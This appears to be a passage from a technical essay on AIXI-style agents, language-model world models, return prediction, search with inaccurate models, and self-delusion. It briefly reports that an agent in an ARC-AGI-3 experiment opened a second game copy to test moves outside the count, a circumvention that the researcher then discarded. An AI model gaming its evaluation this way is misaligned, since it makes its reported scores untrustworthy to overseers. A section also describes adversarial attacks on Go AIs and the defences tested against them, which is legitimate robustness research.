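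That result came from ARC Prize's Standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games. It lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. A second harness, Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra scored up to 99.9% with this harness. At the same reasoning effort setting, it scored 62.7% with Standard and 98.6% with Provider Adapter. An agent apparently does much worse when it has to work out again what it had already understood. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already found that similar changes had a large effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. AIXI doesn't have this problem, because it always has its complete history and unlimited time to interpret it.

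The rise in scores may partly reflect preparation for this kind of game. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder notes that the company could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. It did well on a puzzle with common mechanics but scored below its predecessor on one that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

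### Do successful agents write explicit models?

Some evidence suggests the best models write down the rules they discover. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models", with logical rules and its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. Opus 5 translated some tasks into algebra. These descriptions are in the models' own notation and are not necessarily programs they run. ARC Prize's account does not establish how much the descriptions contributed to the scores, or whether the models planned by searching through possible futures.

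Other researchers build agents that must write a program. *OPINE-World* (2026) and *Tycho* (2026) both describe program-based world models for ARC-AGI-3. The agent in Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, is especially close to AIXI's recipe. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, receives instructions to do three things:

- write a Python model that exactly reproduces every observation so far, as AIXI's surviving programs must;
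- simplify the model repeatedly by replacing special cases with general rules, a rough substitute for AIXI's preference for short programs;
- plan in the model before acting.

While carrying out a plan, the agent compares each new screen with the prediction and stops at the first difference. With GPT-5.5, it solved 15 of the 25 public games completely and scored 58.1%. With GPT-5.4, it solved 8 and scored 41.3%.

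This agent combined several ideas, which *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested in stages. The first version only had to describe the game in words. The second also had to maintain a Python model, the third also had to simplify it, and the fourth also received a fixed program structure and tools for checking the model against past observations. All four could use Python for short calculations. The table shows their scores on the public games.

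| Language model and reasoning effort | Words only | With Python model | With simplification | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

Requiring a program did not help by itself. With GPT-5.5, it lowered the score at both effort settings, perhaps because maintaining the program distracted the agent from the game. The version with all the additions always scored highest, but sometimes only narrowly, and it used about two to three times as much compute as the version with words only. A better language model or more reasoning often made a larger difference than changing the form of the world model.

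In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the words-only version completed all 183 levels, using 41% fewer actions in total than the human players. It scored 96.0%, compared with 98.8% for the version with checking. A strong language model can therefore do well on these games without maintaining an executable world model.

These results come from one attempt per game on the public set, which is easier than the hidden games. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after those games were public, so their training data may include them. In an earlier version of the experiment, one agent apparently opened a second copy of the game to try out moves that would not count. This gave it a perfect simulator without having to learn one. Rodionov discarded the affected results and blocked this method before running the experiments above.

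### Adding planning to a pretrained predictor

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues suggest how a general agent could combine language models with search. They start from the view that pretraining on a broad range of data approximates universal prediction. Following AIXI would then mean adding explicit planning, including search when the agent has to make a decision. They also cite theoretical work in which the predictor does most of AIXI's planning, so the agent might not need much explicit planning in addition.

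A search that followed this recipe closely would use the pretrained model itself to simulate the future, as the 2023 method did for BlocksWorld. Each imagined result would become part of the text on which the model bases its next prediction. If the model learns from its context as a Bayesian mixture would, these results would change the weight it gives to each possible set of rules during the simulation, just as ρUCT updates the context trees with imagined percepts. The search could then value an action because it reveals which rules are correct. A single code world model takes much less compute to run, but its rules stay fixed until the language model rewrites them.

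Genewein and colleagues note that the argument still depends on training that comes close to the ideal predictor. They leave open how closely today's agent software matches the recipe, and how much models trained with rewards already learn to plan internally. They also say that current models have trouble learning continually, handling very long tasks and planning reliably. They call the theoretical arguments for the current approach "neither complete nor conclusive" and do not rule out that it has fundamental flaws.

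## Can the agent do without planning or without a world model?

AIXI plans by finding the best action at every step of every imagined future. Two later agents avoid this by predicting their own behaviour. Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture of environment models but looks for the best action only at the present step. AIQI has no environment model and predicts only how much reward it will get. Under certain conditions, both eventually act almost as well as possible.

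### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) adds a mixture over policies, $\zeta$, to the agent's usual mixture over environment models, $\xi$. The policies serve as hypotheses about how the agent itself behaves. After every action, Bayes' rule gives more weight to the policies that predicted it well.

Self-AIXI picks the action with the highest value on the assumption that it will afterwards act as $\zeta$ predicts. The value of a history $h$ is then

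$$V(h)=\sum_a\zeta(a\mid h)\sum_x\xi(x\mid h,a)\,\big[r+\gamma V(hax)\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Expectimax has a maximum over actions where this formula has an average over predicted actions. The agent still has to average over possible futures, and with a universal mixture it is as incomputable as AIXI. But estimating the value of one way of behaving is usually easier than finding the best way.

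Suppose each round of a game has two moves. Going left first gives a reward of 0.4, whatever the second move is. After going right first, a second move to the right gives 1 and a second move to the left gives 0. The agent knows these rules but expects to make its second move at random. It therefore values going right first at 0.5, which is more than 0.4, so it goes right. It then goes right again because 1 is more than 0. After a few such rounds, $\zeta$ predicts the second move to the right with near certainty, and the value of going right first approaches 1. The agent comes to expect each improvement in its own behaviour, so the next improvement can build on it.

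MuZero similarly trains its policy to predict the results of its own search. Catt and colleagues wanted to explain theoretically why this works.

### Testing self-prediction with context trees

Catt and colleagues also compared two practical agents on five of Veness and colleagues' test problems. Both agents used context trees to model the environment and ran 500 search simulations per decision. The standard agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, chose its rollout actions at random. The other used a second context-tree predictor to guess which actions its own search would choose, much as Veness and colleagues did in their preliminary experiment with learned rollouts. The table shows the average reward over the last 2,000 of 10,000 cycles.

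| Problem | Random rollouts | Self-predicted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.00 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.50 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Rock–paper–scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Self-prediction helped a great deal in the first three problems, but Catt and colleagues found no significant difference in the other two. Each problem was run only once, and the standard agent did surprisingly badly. It scored −1 in the cheese maze, the reward for wandering without finding the cheese, whereas Veness and colleagues' agent had played that maze near-optimally after 2,500 cycles. Exploration may explain the difference, since the exploration schedule in the new experiment gives an agent only about 200 random actions in total.

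Both agents still used tree search, so the experiment shows that self-prediction can improve a search, but not that an agent can do without search.

### A gap in the proof

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected value converges to AIXI's, but the proof needs an assumption that can fail. Suppose the agent in the two-move game has two hypotheses about what it would do after going right first: it would go left next, with weight 0.7, or right again, with weight 0.3. Going right first then has an expected value of only 0.3, so the agent goes left and gets 0.4. Both hypotheses predicted this, so their weights never change, and the agent keeps getting 0.4 forever. It is wrong about itself, because at the second move it would see that going right gives more reward, but it never reaches that move. The dogmatic prior trapped AIXI in the same way with a false belief about the environment.

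To exclude such cases, the proof assumes that the agent is *sensible off-policy*. Roughly, this means that the expected shortfall after the worst next action must be only slightly larger than after the action the agent takes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is about 11% larger. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in some exotic classes of environments.

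Kim and Lee, in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, credit Cole Wyeth with pointing out in 2025 that the proof makes unjustified assumptions. They repair the proof by having the agent take a random action with a small probability $\tau$. In the two-move game, the agent then eventually goes right at the first move by chance. Unless it acts randomly again, it also goes right at the second move, which refutes the wrong hypothesis. Because the agent never stops taking random actions, it comes only within some small $\varepsilon$ of optimal behaviour.

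### AIQI

Kim and Lee developed the repair for their agent AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction). AIQI predicts its *return*, the discounted reward it will receive over the next $H$ steps, rounded down to one of $M$ levels. For each available action, its predictor gives every level a probability. AIQI uses these probabilities to compute each action's average return, without simulating anything, and takes the action with the highest average, except when it occasionally explores at random.

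The predictor learns from past returns, which are known only after a delay. Suppose $H$ is 4 and the agent is about to act in cycle 13. The return that started in cycle 10 includes the reward of cycle 13, so the agent does not know that return yet. AIQI therefore inserts returns into its history only at intervals. In cycle 13, the predictor uses a history with the returns from cycles 1, 5 and 9, all complete. In cycle 14, another predictor uses a history with the returns from cycles 2, 6 and 10. With an interval of $N$ cycles, $N$ predictors take turns.

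Each predictor is a Bayesian mixture of rules for predicting returns, rather than models of the environment. A return depends on the agent's later actions, so these rules have to account for both the environment and the agent's own behavior.

An earlier algorithm, Compress and Control (Veness and others, 2015), also predicts the distribution of returns, but researchers have analysed it only for fully observable environments. Kim and Lee say that it evaluates its policy with a model-based method, but Catt and colleagues list it as having no environment model.

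### Why improving one step at a time is enough

The proof for AIQI compares two quantities. The *one-step gap* is the value the agent could gain by changing only its current action and then continuing as usual. The shortfall, as before, is the value it could gain by switching permanently to the best policy.

AIQI's return predictions become accurate in the long run, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, so its one-step gap becomes small. The remaining gap comes from random exploration, rounding the returns and ignoring rewards after $H$ steps.

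A small one-step gap limits the shortfall, because the best policy can beat the agent in only two ways. It can choose a better action now, which gains at most the one-step gap. Or it can behave better later, which counts for less because of the discount:

$$\text{shortfall now}\;\le\;\text{one-step gap now}+\gamma\times\text{expected shortfall one step later}.$$

The same inequality applies to the later shortfall, and so on. If the one-step gap is at most $d$ at each of the next $L$ steps, and values lie between 0 and 1, then

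$$\text{shortfall}\;\le\;d\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{L-1})+\gamma^L.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, $d=0.005$ and $L=50$, the shortfall is at most about 0.055. An agent that improves only its next action can therefore do almost as well as the best long-term plan, if it can predict the value of its own behaviour.

The inequality concerns an imagined path that the agent might never choose, so the agent's predictions must also be accurate there. Random exploration eventually ensures this, but it can take a very long time. With two actions and a 1% exploration rate, a given sequence of five actions that the agent would otherwise avoid comes up about once in 320 billion attempts.

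The theorem also requires demanding settings. To keep the final shortfall to at most 0.1 with a discount factor of 0.9, AIQI needs 1,000 levels of return, a horizon of 66 steps, 104 predictors and an exploration rate of at most 0.1%.

### AIQI against tree search

Kim and Lee built a practical version, AIQI-CTW, which predicts returns with context trees. They tested it against MC-AIXI-CTW in rock–paper–scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, with eight runs for each problem, and plotted the rewards against computing time. AIQI-CTW performed better in all three.

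The main reason is that AIQI-CTW decides much faster without a search. It played for 100,000 cycles, while MC-AIXI-CTW played for 10,000 and ran 200 search simulations per decision in the two games and 40 in the grid. Veness and colleagues had needed far more search or experience for near-optimal play, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. The experiment shows that return prediction works well when computation is limited, but not that AIQI-CTW learns more from the same experience.

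The theorem does not cover these experiments either, because they used horizons of 2 to 12 steps and only 9 or 13 levels of return.

### Hypotheses that must include the agent

AIXI needs a grain of truth about its environment, while Self-AIXI and AIQI also need one about themselves. Self-AIXI's mixture of policies must include its own policy, and AIQI's return predictors must include the one that correctly predicts AIQI's returns.

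This condition is self-referential because the agent's behaviour depends on its mixture. Adding its present behaviour to the mixture may change that behaviour, and the new behaviour may again be missing from the mixture. Meulemans and colleagues describe the same loop for two agents that model each other. When one agent adds the other's policy to its hypotheses, its own policy changes, and the other agent then has to add the new policy. Avoiding this loop requires a set of hypotheses that already contains the agents that use it.

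*Reflective oracles* provide a formal solution. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, such as whether a program will output 1 with a probability above one half. The programs can query the same oracle, even about themselves. Suppose a program asks this question about itself and outputs 1 only if the answer is no. A definite yes or no would be wrong, but the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half. If it answers yes half of the time, the program outputs 1 half of the time, which is consistent with the oracle answering at random.

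If all the agent's hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle, the agent can be one of them. Fallenstein and others proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist, and Leike and others showed in 2016 that some of them are computable in the limit. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses them to construct a class of strategies with a grain of truth in every computable game. The original work on Self-AIXI had not shown that any interesting class of policies contains Self-AIXI, but Meulemans and colleagues report that the same approach provides one.

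These results prove that the condition can be met, but "computable in the limit" means no one can tell when an answer is final. The context trees in AIQI-CTW are a much smaller class. They have a fixed depth, while the agent's behaviour keeps changing as the trees learn, so AIQI-CTW probably lacks a grain of truth about itself.

### Learning from another player's data

AIQI has a further weakness that AIXI lacks. In the two-move game, suppose AIQI watches a player who, after going right first, goes right again only 20% of the time. The average return is then 0.2 after going right first and 0.4 after going left. AIQI learns these averages correctly, so if it takes over, it goes left. AIXI would learn from the same data that going right twice gives a return of 1, and would play that from the start.

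Kim and Lee use a longer version of this game to prove that AIQI is not self-optimising. AIQI's own exploration could correct the mistake later, but a self-optimising agent has to play well after any history, including one that another player produced. An environment model describes what each action leads to, whoever takes it, whereas a return prediction depends on the behaviour that produced the returns. It also depends on the reward, so AIQI would have to relearn its predictions if the game started to reward something else.

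### Agents that treat themselves as part of the world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Its actions change only the weights of the policies, and its percepts change only the weights of the environment models. Meulemans and colleagues instead propose agents with a single mixture, in which each hypothesis describes a whole *universe* that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. An agent's own action can therefore change its beliefs about everything else.

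This matters when an agent meets others that resemble it. Suppose two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent gives these weights to the four possible universes:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **This agent cooperates** | 0.45 | 0.05 |
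| **This agent defects** | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A conventional agent treats its choice as independent of the other agent's. It expects the other agent to cooperate half the time, so cooperating is worth 1.5 points and defecting is worth 3. The embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the other agent will choose. If it cooperates, it expects the other agent to cooperate with probability 0.9, so cooperating is worth 2.7 points. Defecting is worth only 1.4.

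This is *evidential decision theory*, which judges an action by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. *Causal decision theory* considers only the action's effects and recommends defecting, even against an exact copy. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential version partly because it allows this kind of cooperation and partly because it fits today's large models, which predict actions and observations in a single sequence. They also prove that a Solomonoff-style prior produces such links between agent and environment, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description.

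MC-AIXI-CTW cannot infer from its own actions how similar agents will act, because it never updates its context trees on those actions. The embedded agent can, and this improves its predictions if similar agents do act alike. But if it overestimates the similarity, it may cooperate with an opponent that exploits it.

The embedded agents can plan one step ahead, like Self-AIXI, or several. Suppose an agent plans five steps ahead and learns to predict the actions that result. When it estimates the value of the situation five steps from now, it assumes that it will plan five steps further from there. Its effective horizon grows to ten steps, then fifteen, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues show that, under additional assumptions, such an agent approaches unlimited planning.

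### Language models trained without search

Developers of language models mostly don't use explicit search. They pretrain a model to predict text and then improve it with model-free reinforcement learning. Meulemans and colleagues call this combination remarkably effective for mathematics and programming. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that Monte Carlo tree search had not worked well in developing its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but that reinforcement learning without it had worked well. In Rodionov's experiments with ARC-AGI-3, the strongest language model did almost as well when it did not have to maintain a world model in code.

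The models may still plan. A reasoning model can write out an approach, follow it for a few steps, and drop it when it fails. It can also describe the rules of a game in words.

Meulemans and colleagues criticize the standard training method for using the pretrained predictor only as a starting point for the policy and then reinforcing whatever worked in the past. Past success is a poor guide when other agents are also learning, so they argue that an agent should use its predictor to anticipate how the others will change.

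### Must a general agent contain a world model?

AIQI's guarantee suggests that an agent can do without a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) seems to prove the opposite. It shows that anyone who can query a sufficiently capable agent can reconstruct the rules of its environment from the agent's choices alone.

The theorem concerns agents that accept different goals. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between several sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The environment must have finitely many states and fixed rules, the agent must be able to observe the state fully, and every state must be reachable from every other.

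The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals and see which one it pursues. For example, to find out how often a button opens a door, we could give the agent 100 presses and have it aim for either "the door opens at most $k$ times" or "more than $k$ times". Its first action shows which goal it has picked. If the button works 70% of the time, an ideal agent picks "more than $k$" for every $k$ up to 69 and "at most $k$" from 70 onwards. The value of $k$ at which the agent switches reveals the probability, even if the agent has never stored it as a number.

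For a transition with true probability $P$, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the reconstructed probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P=0.7$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.07 for goals with 101 subgoals and 0.007 for goals with 10,001. Even with $\delta=0.9$, it is at most about 0.02 for the longer goals. An agent that often fails must therefore still have learned accurate rules if it can pursue very long goals. Richens and colleagues also recovered accurate models in experiments with agents that strongly violated the theorem's assumptions about competence.

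The result does not apply to agents that consider only the next step, and a second theorem shows that their choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that act randomly or cannot see the whole state. It also shows that goals that combine at most two alternatives are enough.

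The two claims are compatible. AIQI has no explicit world model, meaning no component that predicts the next percept, but the theorem is only that the agent's policy contains enough information to build one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many kinds of model, from video generators to learned simulators. An agent can satisfy the theorem without having any of these or using the information to look ahead.

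The two results also concern different tasks. AIQI maximises a single reward, and its behaviour may reveal very little about the environment. In the two-move game, the best player always goes right twice, whether the reward for going left is 0.4 or 0.7. An agent that can pursue other goals has to know more about the environment. If AIQI were given a different goal in each episode as part of its observations, and learned to achieve them all, the theorem would apply to it in any environment that met the conditions. Its return predictions would then have to contain the environment's rules in some form.

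Even in a highly capable agent, that hidden model can contain almost no information about rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.1%, for example, then with $\delta=0.1$ and 101 subgoals the theorem allows an error of about 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the probability itself.

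## What goes wrong when search relies on an inaccurate model?

A search looks for the action with the highest predicted reward. A prediction can be high because the action is good or because the model overestimates it. An agent whose model is accurate on average can therefore still make bad decisions, and more search sometimes makes them worse.

### Search selects overestimates

Suppose several actions are equally good, and the model's estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each estimate is correct on average. But the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, which is probably highest because of a large positive error.

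| Actions compared | Average overestimate of the best-looking action |
|---|---|
| 10 | $1.5\sigma$ |
| 100 | $2.5\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | $3.2\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | $3.9\sigma$ |

Smith and Winkler analysed this effect in 2006 and called it the *optimizer's curse*. If the actions are equally good, the agent merely gets less reward than it predicted. The effect does harm when the model is less accurate about some actions than about others.

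For example, an agent might correctly value one familiar plan at 1. It also considers unfamiliar plans, which are all worth 0, but its estimates of them have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. If it considers 10 unfamiliar plans, at least one looks better than the familiar plan 21% of the time. If it considers 100, this happens 90% of the time, so the extra search reduces the agent's average reward from 0.79 to 0.10.

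A Bayesian agent would discount the unreliable estimates. If it knew that the true values of unfamiliar plans vary around 0 with standard deviation $\tau$, it would multiply each estimate by

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With $\tau=0.25$ and $\sigma=0.5$, an estimate of 1.25 shrinks to 0.25, and the agent keeps to the familiar plan. AIXI doesn't need a separate correction, because it already averages an action's value over all the environments it considers possible. If the true environment were drawn from AIXI's prior, the chosen action would on average be worth what AIXI expected. A single fitted model gives one estimate without indicating how reliable it is.

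*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this problem in planners that use visual world models, which predict features of future camera images. The planner samples thousands of action sequences, repeatedly samples new ones close to the best, and then chooses one whose predicted result is close to an image of the goal. When a plan failed, the researchers computed a known solution's predicted distance from the goal. If this was lower than for everything the planner had tried, the search had missed a plan that scored better under the model. Otherwise, the model had ranked a tried plan at least as high as a real solution.

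In PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, most failures came from the search. With a world model called DINO-WM, the known solution had the lowest predicted distance to the goal in 29 of 34 failures. In Metaworld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, the known solution had the lowest predicted distance in none of 67 failures. The typical predicted distance there was 0.32 for the planner's choices and 0.58 for the known solutions, which actually ended at distance 0.

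The distance measure itself was sound. It ranked a successful Metaworld plan above a failed one 94% of the time when it used the plans' real results, but only 54% of the time, barely above chance, when it used the model's predictions.

Jia and colleagues then made the search four times larger. JEPA-WM is a second world model.

| Tasks | World model | Solved with standard search | Solved with larger search |
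|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (96) | DINO-WM | 62 | 70 |
| PushT (96) | JEPA-WM | 68 | 70 |
| Metaworld (112) | DINO-WM | 45 | 43 |
| Metaworld (112) | JEPA-WM | 27 | 34 |

The last increase could easily be due to chance. In Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted distance in 108 of the 112 tasks, but these improvements were almost uncorrelated with changes in the real distance.

More search is still the right fix when the model is good enough. When *IMWM* (2026) replaced a learned model with the environment's true dynamics, the planner barely improved because its limited search kept missing good plans.

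When the model is at fault, one remedy is to stay close to behaviour that is known to work. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, averaging the 30 most similar demonstrations without using the model solved 127, while letting the model choose among the same demonstrations solved at most 87. This remedy needs many demonstrations and the final position of the robot's hand. Without that position, averaging solved only 13 tasks.

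In another test, Jia and colleagues changed only the quality of the model, by storing DINO-WM's predictor with fewer bits per number. They planned in PushT with a search that started from demonstrations. The search solved 86 of 96 tasks with the full-precision model and 6 with the four-bit model. Averaging the demonstrations, which uses no model, solved 53, so planning with a poor enough model was worse than planning without one.

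### Errors compound over simulated steps

Each simulated step starts from the result of the previous one, so an early error affects everything after it. If a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it gets 50 steps in a row right 61% of the time. At 0.9 per step, this falls to 0.5%. The code world model for gin rummy, which got about three quarters of new moves right, would predict ten in a row correctly about 6% of the time.

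When the model predicts numbers, such as positions, the result also depends on whether the environment magnifies small differences. Suppose each step adds an error of 0.01 and multiplies the existing error by $g$. The total error after $h$ steps is

$$0.01\,(1+g+g^2+\dots+g^{h-1}).$$

| $g$ | Error after 10 steps | Error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |

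$g$ is below 1 for a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl, because different starting points lead to the same end, and above 1 for a pole balanced on its tip. The same model error can therefore be harmless in one environment and make long-range planning impossible in another.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured this growth in MuZero. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward that each model predicted with the reward the agent would have received. The errors were close to zero over very short horizons and grew steadily over longer ones, even when the model evaluated the agent's own behaviour over no more steps than it was trained to predict. When Jia and colleagues placed the PushT goal twice as far away, half of DINO-WM's failures became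 cases where the model gave a wrong plan the better score.

More simulations of the same length do not help, because they only estimate the same wrong value more precisely. Longer simulations depend even more on the least accurate predictions. One remedy is to keep simulations short, as MBPO does, but the agent then has to ignore later rewards or rely on a learned estimate of their value, which has errors of its own. Another method, PETS, takes the model's uncertainty into account during search. *pico-WAM* (2026) cites both methods.

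Replanning is often a better use of computation than a larger search. The agent carries out the start of its plan, observes what happened and plans again from there, which removes the accumulated error. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), planning only once lowered success in every comparison at the same search budget per plan. In a maze task, replanning with 1,920 action sequences per episode succeeded 89.6% of the time, compared with 77.1% for a single plan chosen from 9,000. But in PushT, the single large search succeeded 67.4% of the time and replanning 36.1%. The single search also did better there when both methods had the same total budget, so replanning is a poor use of computation if each new search is too small to find a good plan.

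An exact mixture's predictions spread over more possible futures as the simulation gets longer, so the agent's plans reflect its growing uncertainty. MuZero's deterministic model predicts only one future, however unreliable that prediction has become.

### Models are least accurate about unfamiliar behaviour

Search is useful because it can find better actions than those the agent has taken, but a learned model is trained on those past actions and can be less accurate for others. In a study of MuZero, He and colleagues listed every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments, and ranked the sequences by how likely MuZero was to choose them. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences.

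They also used models saved early in training to evaluate the same agent's later, better behaviour. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Search with an early model may therefore come across a better policy without identifying it as better.

To see how this affects planning, He and colleagues replaced MuZero's learned value with random rollouts, so that the search relied more heavily on the model. When they then removed the learned policy that guides the search, search in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but far less well than the same search with the true rules. With the learned policy restored, search improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

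The learned policy thus saves simulations and keeps the search near familiar behaviour, where the model is more accurate. However, this means the search finds only modest improvements. More simulations eventually lead it to actions to which the policy assigns low probability, where the model is least reliable. The lasting solution is new experience, because an agent that tries an overrated action gets the data to correct its estimate. This evidence comes from three deterministic environments, so it may not apply to MuZero's play in Go or chess.

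AIXI can also be wrong about untried actions, but when it decides whether to try one, it takes into account all the environment models that make different predictions about that action.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, searches with the exact rules of Go, so only its learned policy and its estimates of who is winning can be wrong. It still has serious blind spots, which opponents can search for.

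*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary, a neural network trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo does not recognise the danger in time. The adversary loses to human amateurs, yet it beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games. A human expert learned to win with the same *cyclic attack*.

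Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers added positions from known attacks to its training games.
- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds.
- They built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the usual type was the cause.

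They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. In the table, *visits* measure how much the defending program searches before each move. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

| Defence | New attack | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions (December 2023) | Non-cyclic "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions (December 2023) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
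| Known attack positions (December 2023) | The same cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Known attack positions (May 2024) | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from a separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

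The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research institute FAR.AI.

More search helps KataGo resist attacks but does not reliably stop them. The original adversary could still beat KataGo when it searched 10 million visits per move. In a LessWrong discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains why search works better against some attacks than others. The gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, exploits a blind spot only two or three moves deep, so search can correct it fairly easily. Cyclic groups lead to longer fights and come in a huge number of variations. They are also rare when KataGo plays against itself, so its training includes too few examples of them.

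Training works against an attack that stays the same. According to FAR.AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, a May 2023 version of KataGo beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games even without search. Defending against the next variation of the attack is much harder. The separate attacker in the table used less than 5% as much compute as the program it attacked.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) later tried another change to the network as a defence. It alternated the layers of a conventional Go network with transformer layers, which connect distant parts of the board more easily. On 24 published games by the original adversary, this reduced the paper's measure of the attack's probability from 70.4% to 23.9%. But these games came from a fixed attack, and the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested did better against old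 attacks than against new ones.

Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger variety of attacks, which requires finding each one with less compute. In their nine rounds of training, the attackers took 18 times as much compute to train as the defender. They also suggest using programs that keep learning while an opponent looks for weaknesses.

### Mistaking actions for evidence

The final problem can occur even if a model predicts its training data perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A sequence model trained on recordings of the expert learns that whichever box is opened contains the prize.

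This prediction is correct as long as the expert chooses the box. If the model chooses a box without information about where the prize is, it still predicts a prize with certainty, because it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it. The true probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*.

A planner with this model would not gather information. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and learning where it is reduces the reward by 0.1. Guessing has an expected reward of 0.5, and finding out first yields 0.9. But the model predicts a reward of 1 for opening either box immediately, so the planner guesses.

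Feedback does not always correct the delusion. In another of their examples, one of five levers pays a reward with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that imitates the expert might pull lever 3 and get no reward. The missing reward is a third as likely if lever 3 is the best as it is if another lever is. But an expert is six times as likely to pull lever 3 if it is the best. The model counts both its own pull and the missing reward as evidence, so after the failure it becomes more confident that lever 3 is the best.

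| Pulls of lever 3, all without reward | Belief that lever 3 is best, with actions as evidence | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.1% |

Ortega and colleagues simulated this game for 20 rounds. In two of three runs, the model that treated its actions as evidence mostly pulled a wrong lever. In the first of those two runs, it pulled lever 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and received only five rewards.

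The remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as *interventions*, which change what happens next but reveal nothing about hidden facts that the agent did not know when it acted. With $\theta$ for the best lever, $a$ for the action and $o$ for the result, the two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a),$$

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

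The second formula leaves out $P(a\mid\theta)$, the probability that the expert would have taken the action. This formula produces the correct beliefs in the table, and in all three simulated runs that used it, the model ended up mostly pulling the best lever.

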